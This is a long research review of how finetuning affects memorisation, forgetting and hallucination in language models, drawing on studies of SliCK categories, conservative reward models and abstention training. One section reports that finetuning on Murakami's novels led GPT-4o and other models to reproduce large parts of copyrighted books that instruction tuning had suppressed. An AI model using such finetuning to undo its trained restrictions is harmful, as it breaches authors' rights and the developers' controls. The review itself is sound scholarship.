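Savine found no correlation between a text's perplexity under the base model and its later memorisation. Savine used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices, to finetune Llama 2 7B on roughly 3,000 medical reports about drug side effects, averaging 36 tokens each. To test memorisation, Savine gave the model the first half of a report and measured the longest run of text its output shared with the second half.

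Savine's explanation is that the reports are too similar. If they are all about equally surprising to the base model, perplexity cannot predict which ones it will memorise. Repeated exposure could also explain the result. The tested reports appeared eight times each, which may be enough for the model to learn even the more surprising ones, whereas most sequences in the data of Borkar and colleagues appeared once. The scoring differed too. Savine gave partial credit for a suffix of roughly 18 tokens, while Borkar and colleagues required an exact match over 50. Savine did find that memorised reports had low perplexity under the finetuned model, but that is close to true by definition, since a model that reproduces a text gives it a high probability.

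An earlier paper, *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. The researchers inserted synthetic sequences into pretraining data and then tried to detect them. For long sequences repeated 1,000 times, their detection score rose from about 0.65 for low-perplexity sequences to 0.8 for high-perplexity ones, where 0.5 is chance. Repeating short and medium-length sequences 100 times did not improve detection.

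Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data, which doesn't require the model to be able to recite it. A surprising text may be easier to detect because its loss can fall further during training, but it can still be harder to reproduce word for word.

### Removing risky passages, and larger models

Borkar and colleagues tested their classifier by removing the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk and finetuning Qwen-2.5 1.5B again. Memorisation fell from 3.72% to 1.87% on The Stack and from 4.87% to 2.90% on WildChat, and it almost disappeared on web pages, books and mathematics. Removing a random 10% of The Stack reduced it only to 3.65%. Filtering with the classifier raised perplexity on held-out text by at most 1.6% and changed accuracy on five benchmarks by at most 1.7 points. For web pages and books, removing the most surprising text instead would leave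 nearly all of the risky passages in place.

In a test on separate data, the riskiest 10% had contained 86% of the memorised sequences, so one might have expected a larger fall on The Stack. The model may have memorised some of the remaining passages in place of the removed ones.

Across five Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the memorisation rate grew as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.83 for web pages, 0.43 for code and 0.39 for chat logs. With these exponents, a model ten times larger would memorise 6.8, 2.7 and 2.5 times as many sequences, respectively. These estimates are rough because they come from only five model sizes, and the 95% interval for the code exponent runs from 0.15 to 0.72. The largest model memorised nearly everything the smallest one did, plus many other sequences that were harder to predict. For code, the prediction score fell from 0.97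 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.91 at 14 billion. The link between memorisation and closeness to pretraining may therefore be weaker in models much larger than these.

### Over-memorisation

A model can also fit its training examples too closely in a way that the extraction test would not measure. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Between the third and tenth epochs, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, went from 75.6% to 76.4%, while the perplexity of the test's reference solutions rose about 4.5-fold. The researchers call this over-memorisation. In ordinary overfitting, test accuracy would also have fallen.

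Accuracy and perplexity can part ways because a problem usually has several valid solutions and the loss rewards only one. For each token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for that token is

p(token) − 1 for the reference token, and p(token) for every other token

Each update therefore raises the probability of the reference token and lowers that of all the alternatives, including those that lead to the same answer. Suppose a solution could start by adding two prices or by multiplying one of them, and the training examples always add. After ten epochs, the model adds with near certainty and still gets the right total. If the reference solution to a test problem multiplies instead, the model gives it a very low probability, and perplexity rises sharply.

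Ruan and colleagues compared the two checkpoints on several other measures:

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K accuracy with a neutral opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less similar benchmarks | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Membership inference score (50 is chance) | 58.5 | 72.2 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. At epoch 10 most answers had a confidence above 0.9, so confidence was a poor guide to which were right. The accuracy losses are only about two points and come from one pair of checkpoints, and accuracy improved on one of the six benchmarks. The loss of variety is better established, because repeated answers to the same question became less diverse in all three model families tested.

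Over-memorisation is weak evidence about the effects of finetuning on distant data, because the training solutions were ordinary. Its main causes were high learning rates and many epochs. The success of one remedy is also evidence against surprising tokens as the cause. Ruan and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by one minus its probability, which shifts the weight of training towards tokens to which the model assigns low probability. After ten epochs, test perplexity was less than half that of ordinary finetuning, and average accuracy on the six other benchmarks was 60.9%, compared with 58.1%.

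### Finetuning that releases pretraining text

Finetuning can also make a model reproduce passages that the finetuning data do not contain. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) finetuned three large models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to write out a passage of a book from a plot summary. After finetuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced passages by more than 30 other authors from summaries of their books, in some cases covering over 80% of a book. Before finetuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average, with no matching run longer than 26 words.

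Coverage includes any run of at least five matching words in any of 100 attempts per excerpt, and about three-quarters of the matched text was in runs of fewer than ten words. But the longest runs exceeded 460 words, which chance cannot explain. The models had memorised these books in pretraining. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which is public, could already reproduce much of the text. Instruction tuning had suppressed this ability, and finetuning on Murakami restored most of it.

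Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Virginia Woolf's novels, which are almost certainly in the pretraining data, and with synthetic stories, which are almost certainly not. Finetuning on Woolf's novels led to about as much verbatim recall as finetuning on Murakami's, while finetuning on the synthetic stories led to hardly any. Here too, the data closer to pretraining had the larger effect, though the synthetic stories also differ from published novels in style, which may account for part of the gap.

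## How models learn facts they did not know

Learning a new fact differs from memorising a passage. In the founding experiment on learning new facts, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether finetuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it worse at recalling those it does.

### Varying the share of unknown facts

The researchers took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata entries into questions such as "Where was X born?" They sorted the examples into the four SliCK categories and built finetuning sets of 6,142 examples each, with between 0 and 100% Unknown examples. Every set had the same mix of 12 question types, so differences in question type could not explain differences in the results. The researchers finetuned PaLM 2-S on each set and compared the model at the early stop with the model after 50 epochs.

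Test accuracy was lower when a larger share of the examples were Unknown, both at the early stop and after 50 epochs, and the drop was larger after 50 epochs. But in a set of fixed size, more Unknown examples also means fewer Known ones, so the drop could have come from a shortage of useful examples. To check this, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set and finetuned again on the rest. At the early stop, the deletion made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained only on the Known examples had lost very little accuracy since the early stop, while models trained on the full sets had lost more, and their loss grew with the number of Unknown examples.

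The harm comes late in training because models learn unknown facts slowly. At the early-stopping point, the model answered most of the Known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Its accuracy on the development set fell as it gradually learned the rest in later epochs.

The researchers also built sets from a single category. The table gives accuracy at the early stop and after 50 epochs.

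| Finetuning set | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% |

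The overall figures look low because a third of the 10,481 test questions are Unknown, and no finetuning set helped much with those. Training on Unknown facts alone did by far the most damage. Based on the number of test questions in each category, the model's correct answers between the two checkpoints fell by about 980 on HighlyKnown questions and 440 on MaybeKnown ones, and rose by about 200 on the others. Most of the fall therefore came from forgetting facts. Training only on Unknown facts is an extreme case, though. With the natural mix, in which roughly a third of the examples are Unknown, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell by only 2.5 points, even after 50 epochs.

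### Why MaybeKnown examples worked best

Finetuning on HighlyKnown examples did no harm, but MaybeKnown examples worked better. At the early stop, the model finetuned on HighlyKnown examples answered 60.1% of the MaybeKnown questions correctly, compared with 69.9% for the model finetuned on MaybeKnown examples. The two models did about equally well on HighlyKnown questions.

The size of the loss probably explains this. The model already gives HighlyKnown answers a high probability, so once it has learned the format, these examples leave almost nothing to correct. It produces MaybeKnown answers with only some prompts, so training on them can strengthen the link between a plain question and the stored fact. This also seems to help with other facts that the model recalls unreliably.

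Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two other models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, on MaybeKnown facts alone in *Gradual Learning*, using LoRA. They classified about 169,000 facts before and after finetuning. In Qwen2, 3,192 of the 34,426 HighlyKnown facts (9%) dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. No HighlyKnown fact dropped that far when they retested the original model, so the random choice of prompts does not explain the change. In Llama 3, 1% of HighlyKnown facts dropped that far after finetuning.

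Qwen2's test accuracy peaked at 33.0% by the eighth epoch and fell to 30.5% after 25 epochs, whereas PaLM 2-S's accuracy fell only 0.4 points by epoch 50. MaybeKnown examples therefore reduce forgetting but do not always prevent it. A second round of finetuning on an updated set of MaybeKnown facts and a sample of HighlyKnown ones raised each model's peak accuracy by less than a point.

### The regression and what it can show about cause

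To put a number on the harm, Gekhman and colleagues counted, after every epoch of every run, how many training questions the model answered correctly. They then fitted a linear equation for test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share fitted) − 8.3 × (unknown share fitted)

Accuracy is in per cent. The "known share fitted" is the number of Known examples that the model has learned to answer, divided by the total number of finetuning examples. The "unknown share fitted" is the number of Unknown examples it has learned to answer, divided by the same total.

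For a training set that is half Unknown, the equation predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%, when the model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones. Once it has learned the Unknown half as well, predicted accuracy falls by 8.3 × 0.5, or 4.15 points, to 36.4%. The real model trained on this mix scored 43.0% at the early stop and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both scores are about 2.4 points above the prediction, but the real fall of 4.2 points almost matches the predicted 4.15. The equation is less accurate for the set with only Unknown examples, where it predicts a fall of at most 8.3 points and the real fall was 11.7.

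The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy, but this is weak evidence about cause. Its data points are checkpoints, and as a run goes on, the model learns more Unknown facts, its weights move further from the base model, and it fits its training examples more closely. A regression across checkpoints can't separate the effects of these changes. Successive epochs of one run also resemble each other, so the data contain less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

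The controlled comparisons are better evidence. Deleting the Unknown examples prevented most of the late decline, but it also halved the training set, which cut the number of weight updates in 50 epochs from about 2,400 to about 1,200. The single-category sets avoid this problem because they are all the same size. After the same number of updates, the model trained on MaybeKnown facts had lost 0.4 points since its early stop and the model trained on Unknown facts had lost 11.7, so long training alone can't explain the harm.

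It is less clear which property of the Unknown examples is responsible. Researchers can't randomly assign which real facts a model knows, so Unknown facts may differ from known ones in other ways. They probably concern more obscure people and places, and they start with a higher loss, which tends to mean larger updates. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the forgetting with real facts in three other models, but the random identifiers did little harm in their experiments, so newness alone can't be enough.

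Accuracy also falls on question types that were not in the finetuning set. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven such types, such as "Who founded X?", and found drops of up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the types used in finetuning. They suggest that the model learns to give answers that its stored knowledge doesn't support, while Kaplan and colleagues attribute forgetting to interference between facts about similar names.

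### New facts in a model trained from scratch

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of closed pretraining data by pretraining their own model on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, and the sentences that state them vary. The researchers tested the model's knowledge of each person with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it could not score well by memorising wording. The model has 44 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

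A model with no information about individuals could still learn how common each birthplace or employer is. Its average loss on these attributes would then equal their entropy, which the researchers use as a "no knowledge" baseline. In pretraining, the model reached this baseline quickly, stayed there for a while, and then began to learn about individuals. Shortly afterwards, its loss on people who were not in the training data rose above the baseline. Its predictions for these people had therefore moved away from the true frequencies, and it had started to give confident and mostly wrong answers about them.

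A model can therefore hallucinate about unknown people before any finetuning. However, the small model was less confident about them than about people it knew, so its confidence gave some indication of which answers were unreliable.

Zucchet and colleagues then finetuned the model on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With longer finetuning, the model did eventually learn the new facts. Replay, which mixes biographies of the original people into the finetuning data, reduced how much old knowledge the model had lost by the end but did not prevent the initial drop.

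Finetuning on people the model had already seen, but only rarely, did not cause this collapse. Accuracy on this group rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, which fits the good results with MaybeKnown facts.

The model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, hardly changed during finetuning. A toy network without attention, trained to associate random keys with values, showed the same collapse. These results suggest that the new facts disrupt associations stored in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately.

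The small model forgot old facts before it learned new ones, whereas PaLM 2-S mostly forgot old facts while it was learning new ones. Early stopping would therefore not have helped the small model. The difference may be due to the similarity between old and new facts. All the invented people have the same kinds of names and attributes, so new facts may interfere with old ones far more than in a varied set of real questions. Training length does not explain the difference, because the early stop for PaLM 2-S came after roughly 240 to 480 updates, about as many as the small model needed to collapse.

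Early in finetuning, PaLM 2-S also had to learn a question format, and the gain from learning it may have hidden some forgetting. At the early stop, the model finetuned only on Unknown facts already scored about three points lower on HighlyKnown questions than the model finetuned on HighlyKnown facts. But the larger models that Kaplan and colleagues tested, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, followed the same order as PaLM 2-S, so the early collapse may be specific to the small model or its data.

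### Early stopping and filtering

Early stopping takes almost no extra work, and on the half-Unknown set it gave an accuracy of 43.0%, compared with 38.8% without it. However, it works because training ends before the model has learned the new facts. In the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, before the model had learned most of the new facts. By the end of training, the model could answer 95% of the questions about new facts, but only 78% of those about held-out known facts.

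A developer who only wants to teach a format can stop training when held-out accuracy peaks and lose nothing. If the purpose is to teach new facts, stopping there means the model won't learn most of them. Training only the attention layers has the same drawback. It left held-out accuracy at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. Early stopping also depends on a single good stopping point, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that in a mixture of many tasks, each task may have a different one.

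Filtering out Unknown examples makes it matter less when training stops, but it requires identifying those examples first. Categorising the whole dataset with SliCK took more than 15 million model runs, and SliCK doesn't suit long responses, which usually mix Known and Unknown claims.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) filter long responses claim by claim. A second model splits each response into claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

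One experiment tested the effect of unknown claims directly by finetuning Qwen3 4B on three versions of the same data. The versions had the same prompts and the same number of refusals, and differed only in the share of claims the model already knew. The finetuned models were then asked for biographies of 500 people, and their claims were checked against Wikipedia. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the other reported figures.

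| Known share of claims in finetuning | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,490 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,540 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,730 | 39.1% |

Compared with the half-known version, complete filtering removed more than 60% of the unsupported claims, but also more than a third of the supported ones. Part of the improvement comes from the refusals, since the model presumably declined to write about the people it knew least. The results don't follow the straight line that Gekhman and colleagues found. Raising the share of known claims from 0% to 50% hardly changed the share of supported claims, and almost all the benefit came with the removal of the remaining unknown claims. This comparison covers one small model, and the three versions differed somewhat in claims per response.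 It also includes unsupported claims about people the base model never knew, so it does not measure forgetting alone.

The method also takes a lot of resources. Becker and colleagues consider it more useful for diagnosing a dataset than as a complete procedure for preparing all finetuning data.

An alternative is to keep the Unknown questions but replace their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the half-Unknown set. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early stop and 55.6% after 50 epochs, and 61.8% of its answers were right both times. This seems to have prevented most of the overfitting. At the early stop, the model answered 36.3% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43.0% for the ordinary model, and 22.4% incorrectly, compared with 57.0%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.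 Like filtering, this method doesn't teach the model the new facts.

### Whether a model can use the facts it has learned

A finetuned model can score highly on its training questions and still fail to combine the new facts it learned from them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) finetuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts. The base models knew at most about 6% of these facts. For example, the researchers trained the models to answer which gene is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin), then tested them on which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. The models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18% of the questions that required chaining them.

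The models did much better, scoring 77 to 98%, on questions that asked which entity two trained facts had in common. The answer is often one the model already gave in training, so it may not need to combine the two facts.

The model failed the chained questions even though it had stored some of the necessary information. Dai and colleagues copied the internal representation of the entity in the question from one layer of the network to another, which adds no new information. This raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on biomedical facts from 7.8% to 44.0%. The 44.0% is an upper limit, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best layers. They conclude that finetuning often stores a fact in layers where multi-step reasoning can't use it.

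A model can learn a fact and still fail to give it when asked directly in a new form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on sentences like "The capital of X is Y", with invented capitals. The model could complete this sentence for 99.5% of the facts, but it gave none of the capitals when prompted with "- Capital of X:". Training for four times as long did not help.

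Earlier practice with different facts did help. Another copy of the model first saw other countries' capitals in five forms, such as a question and a line of dialogue, but never in the list form used in the test. It then learned the new capitals from plain sentences only, as before, and gave 97.7% of them in list form. The figure was 90.0% after practice on currencies instead of capitals, and still 63.9% after practice on capitals paired with the wrong countries. The model had evidently learned something about retrieving facts that did not depend on the facts themselves. This supports the view of Gekhman and colleagues that finetuning is better at teaching a model to use its knowledge than at adding to it.

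Short-answer tests can overstate or understate what a model has learned. They can overstate it when they repeat the training format or when their questions are too close to the training questions. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, S and colleagues (2026) finetuned a Llama 2 chat model on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. The model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but those questions closely resembled the training questions. A test in an unfamiliar format can miss facts that the model has stored. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes recalling a fact from recognising it and reports that these abilities emerge at different points in training, so a test of recall alone can also miss part of what a model has learned.

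The same uncertainty affects the evidence on forgetting. When a finetuned model no longer answers a question correctly, it may have lost the fact or only the ability to retrieve it, and Gekhman and colleagues deliberately count both as hallucinations. According to Becker and colleagues' summary, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) identifies recall rather than storage as the main limit on how accurately models answer from memory. If that also holds after finetuning, some of the facts that PaLM 2-S seemed to forget may still have been in its weights.

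## Whether finetuning teaches models to answer beyond their knowledge

SFT on unfamiliar facts may teach a model to make something up when it has no answer. This concern is separate from forgetting because it involves questions the base model could never answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder summarised. Goldberg (2023) gives a longer version in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Later experiments support much of this argument, but they also show that developers can use the same effect to teach a model to decline to answer.

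### The behaviour-cloning argument

Schulman pictures a base model as a graph of facts, and finetuning as learning a simple function that looks things up in the graph. If the finetuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi", a model that has this fact in its graph learns to output facts it has stored. If the data also include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer, *Solo*, was not in the pretraining data, the same training teaches the model to answer without having the fact. Schulman calls this kind of training behaviour cloning, because the model copies the behaviour of a writer whose knowledge differed from its own.

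Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from memory. Summarising a supplied text or writing a story does not raise the problem. The argument has four premises:

1. SFT rewards the target answer whether or not the model knows it.
2. On an unfamiliar example, the model has nothing stored from which to derive the answer.
3. The best remaining way to lower the loss is to give an answer of the right form, such as a plausible film title.
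4. The model does the same with unfamiliar questions after training.

Premise 1 follows from the loss, −ln p, which has no term for what the model knows. Premise 2 needs a qualification, because the model can also memorise the question-answer pair. Goldberg considers such memorisation harmless but of little use, since the training is meant to improve answers to other questions. Gekhman and colleagues found that models memorise new facts slowly, so premise 2 is roughly true for a finetuning run of ordinary length.

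Conversely, if the target is "I don't know" but the model knows the answer, training teaches it to withhold information. Annotators can't reliably avoid either mistake, because they don't know what the model knows. Goldberg concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning, which gives made-up answers a low score.

One reader of Goldberg's post objected that, in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models hallucinated less after SFT than before it, and less than models that also went through reinforcement learning. But this compares whole stages of training, which change many things at once. To test the argument, researchers have to vary only the unfamiliar examples.

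### The best guess for a model that knows nothing

Kang and colleagues ran such tests, starting from an exact version of premise 3. They define the best guess as the single prediction that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar finetuning examples:

best guess = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, targetᵢ)

P has to be the same for every question, whatever the question asks. In SFT, the P with the lowest loss is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. If 100 unfamiliar multiple-choice questions have 25 answers each of A, B, C and D, a model that always gives each letter a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Giving A 0.40 and the other letters 0.20 each would raise the loss to 1.44. If 50 of the answers are B and 50 are C, giving these two letters 0.50 each lowers the loss to ln 2, or 0.69, although the model still has no information about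 any individual question.

The researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Half of the examples were unfamiliar by their unfamiliarity score. In one version, the answers to both familiar and unfamiliar examples were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the answers to the familiar examples were still spread evenly, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C.

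On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on evenly spread answers moved towards 25% for each letter. The other model moved towards 50% each for B and C, whichever letter was correct. If it had only learned the overall letter frequencies in its training set, it would have moved towards 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D. Its default therefore seems to come specifically from the unfamiliar examples, as premises 3 and 4 require.

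### Three ways to label trivia questions

Kang and colleagues also finetuned the model on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, with three sets of labels. With one set, every example had its true answer, and the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. With another, the unfamiliar examples were labelled "I don't know" instead, and the model gave that answer more often as the questions became less familiar. With both sets, it answered most familiar questions correctly.

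The remaining set of labels was a control that put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen examples. The model trained on it said "I don't know" about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones, so the number of refusals in the data can't explain why the model trained on targeted labels refused selectively. That model must have had some internal signal of how well it knew an answer, and SFT connected the refusals to that signal. This weakens Goldberg's case that only reinforcement learning can teach a model to refuse selectively, provided that the developer can first find out which questions the model can answer.

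Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with Mistral 7B. They used LoRA throughout, so the results may not carry over to long full finetuning runs, where a model may memorise more of the unfamiliar answers. They also acknowledge that their account is about entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

The trivia experiment also leaves open whether unfamiliar answers caused the guessing. The model trained on true answers guessed when it didn't know, but a model finetuned only on familiar questions might have guessed as freely, since it wouldn't have seen a refusal either. The experiment by Becker and colleagues that varied the share of known claims helps to answer this, because it kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed. The model finetuned only on unknown claims attempted almost every biography, while the one finetuned only on known claims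 declined over 40% of them. This is more direct evidence that unfamiliar answers make a model attempt questions it would otherwise decline.

Such guesses can also arise before finetuning. The small model that Zucchet and colleagues trained from scratch already gave confident wrong answers about unknown people during pretraining.

### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, the best guess depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues gave the model +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. For abstaining, it got −3 in one experiment and 0 in another. If a guess has a probability p of being right, its average reward is

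2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

If a model guesses among four options with no knowledge, its probability p of being correct is 0.25 and its average reward is −1.75. That is better than −3, so a model that loses 3 points for abstaining should always guess. If abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when p is above 0.6.

As questions became less familiar, the models trained with a −3 penalty for abstaining guessed at random, while those trained with no penalty abstained. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach guessing as readily as SFT can. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says that post-training commonly makes the mistake of penalising "I don't know" as much as an error. Vempala proposes giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

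Goldberg pointed out that reinforcement learning cannot reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it. Kang and colleagues dealt with this by first using SFT to make the model abstain on 50% of the MMLU questions and 40% of the trivia questions. Reinforcement learning then only had to teach it when to abstain.

### Reward models that overestimate

A program can check a trivia answer against a list, but it can't check a biography that way, so developers often score long responses with a reward model, a language model finetuned to score text. The reward model also has gaps in its knowledge, so some of its scores are guesses. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones, and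 when they were all wrong, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

A reward model does more harm by scoring false claims too high than by scoring true ones too low. For biographies and for the plots of books and films, Kang and colleagues used a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. A draft with four true facts and two invented ones should get 8 − 6 = 2 points, or 8 without the inventions. If the reward model scores the inventions as true, the draft gets 12 points, and training encourages the language model to invent more. If it instead scores two of the true facts as false, training encourages the language model to leave them out, so a biography loses some detail but gains no false claims.

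The researchers therefore built what they call conservative reward models:

1. Finetune the base model to write biographies or plot summaries.
2. Let it write responses to a set of prompts.
3. Label the facts in these responses as true or false.
4. Finetune another copy of the same base model on the labels, to serve as the reward model.

When the writing model goes beyond its knowledge, most of what it writes is false. The reward model comes from the same base model and has much the same gaps, so most of the unfamiliar claims in its training data have low scores. It therefore learns to be conservative, giving low scores when it is uncertain. A standard reward model was trained for comparison on GPT-3.5 responses, which can contain true statements that Llama 2 7B cannot check. Unlike the conservative one, this model greatly overestimated the rewards of unfamiliar responses.

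The table gives the average share of true facts in the final models' responses, as reported in the first version of the paper by Kang and colleagues.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning produced about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

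The same automatic fact-checker, FActScore, supplied the labels for both reward models and the final scores. Training may have exploited some of its errors, but this can't easily explain the gap between the two reward models. A more serious concern is that some of the conservative reward model's advantage may come from a match in style. It was trained on responses much like the ones it later scored, while the standard one was trained on another model's writing.

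### Ignoring the subject's name

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, finetuning on unfamiliar examples determined what a model did when it didn't know the answer. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that such finetuning can also make a model guess even when it has the answer stored.

Consider the question "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" A model can use the name to recall a stored fact, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation such as "actor". If the name brings up little, relying on the word "occupation" is the easier way to lower the loss. Ghosal and colleagues worked this out for a transformer with a single layer, in which finetuning changes the attention to the subject's name in proportion to a difference:

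change in attention to the name ∝ relevance of the name − relevance of the question word

Finetuning changes how much attention the model pays to a token based on the token's relevance, which is how much its stored associations would correct the error in the current prediction. Training increases attention to a person's name when the fact about them is well stored, but can reduce it when the fact is poorly stored. Because all questions about occupations share the same question word, attention then shifts away from the name in all of them, including questions about people the model knows well. The model loses weakly stored facts first, because it needs to pay more attention to the name to recall them.

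To test this in a real model, the researchers took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split them into a set about popular subjects and a set about obscure ones. Both sets had the same types of question and the same answers, so they differed mainly in how well the model was likely to know the subjects. The test questions all had other answers, so a model repeating "actor" would get no credit.

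A 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered 44.5% of the test questions correctly after finetuning on popular subjects and 37.4% after finetuning on obscure ones. Its attention to the names was also weaker after finetuning on obscure subjects, as the theory predicts. The two versions did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, and the gap grew as less popular ones were added. This suggests that the advantage did not come from matching the popularity of the training and test subjects, which would have made the gap largest at the popular end.

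Finetuning on obscure subjects was still better than no finetuning, since the original model scored 20.1% when given only the question. Part of that improvement must come from learning the answer format. On history questions from MMLU, the Llama model scored 61.4% after finetuning on the more familiar half of the data, 55.6% after the less familiar half and 58.8% after all of it. On two sets of short-answer questions, a random half of the data worked almost as well as the most popular half. Including a moderate number of well-known facts therefore seems to prevent most of the damage from obscure ones.

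Finetuning on facts the model already knows can still cause harm. In a simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, the model had seen every fact in pretraining and could recall all of them in their original form, yet finetuning on the rarer facts gave worse results than finetuning on the more common ones. The gap shrank with longer pretraining. In the larger models, it remained even though the researchers tuned early stopping separately for each dataset.

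The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The proof covers only one layer, and the attention measurements show only a correlation. Kaplan and colleagues ran an experiment that separates guessing from interference, and they favour interference as the explanation for lost facts.

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023) found that finetuned models also answered too often with rare entities that appeared in the finetuning data, and not often enough with common entities that seldom appeared there. Beyond a certain point, the harm from this outweighed the benefit of finetuning.

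### Small models trained on larger models' answers

Schulman predicted that small models finetuned on ChatGPT's output, as in the Alpaca recipe, would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more, because they know less than the model they imitate.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested whether finetuning teaches models to answer beyond their knowledge. They had two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, answer the training questions from TriviaQA. For each model, they labelled a question with the correct answer if the model got it right, and with "I don't know" otherwise. They then finetuned the 7B model on each set of labels and tested it on 17,524 other questions.

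| Source of labels | Epochs | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 1 | 7,205 | 675 | 9,644 |
| 13B model | 1 | 8,390 | 1,168 | 7,966 |
| 7B model | 5 | 6,614 | 426 | 10,484 |
| 13B model | 5 | 7,475 | 1,134 | 8,915 |

The larger model's labels led to 125% more wrong answers on average over five checkpoints. Wee and Baghdadi regard this as confirming the hypothesis, but those labels also led to about 11% more correct answers. The 13B model knew more, so its labels included fewer refusals, and the finetuned model may simply have learned to answer more often. A control like Kang and colleagues', with the same number of refusals placed differently, would distinguish this effect from that of a mismatch in knowledge.

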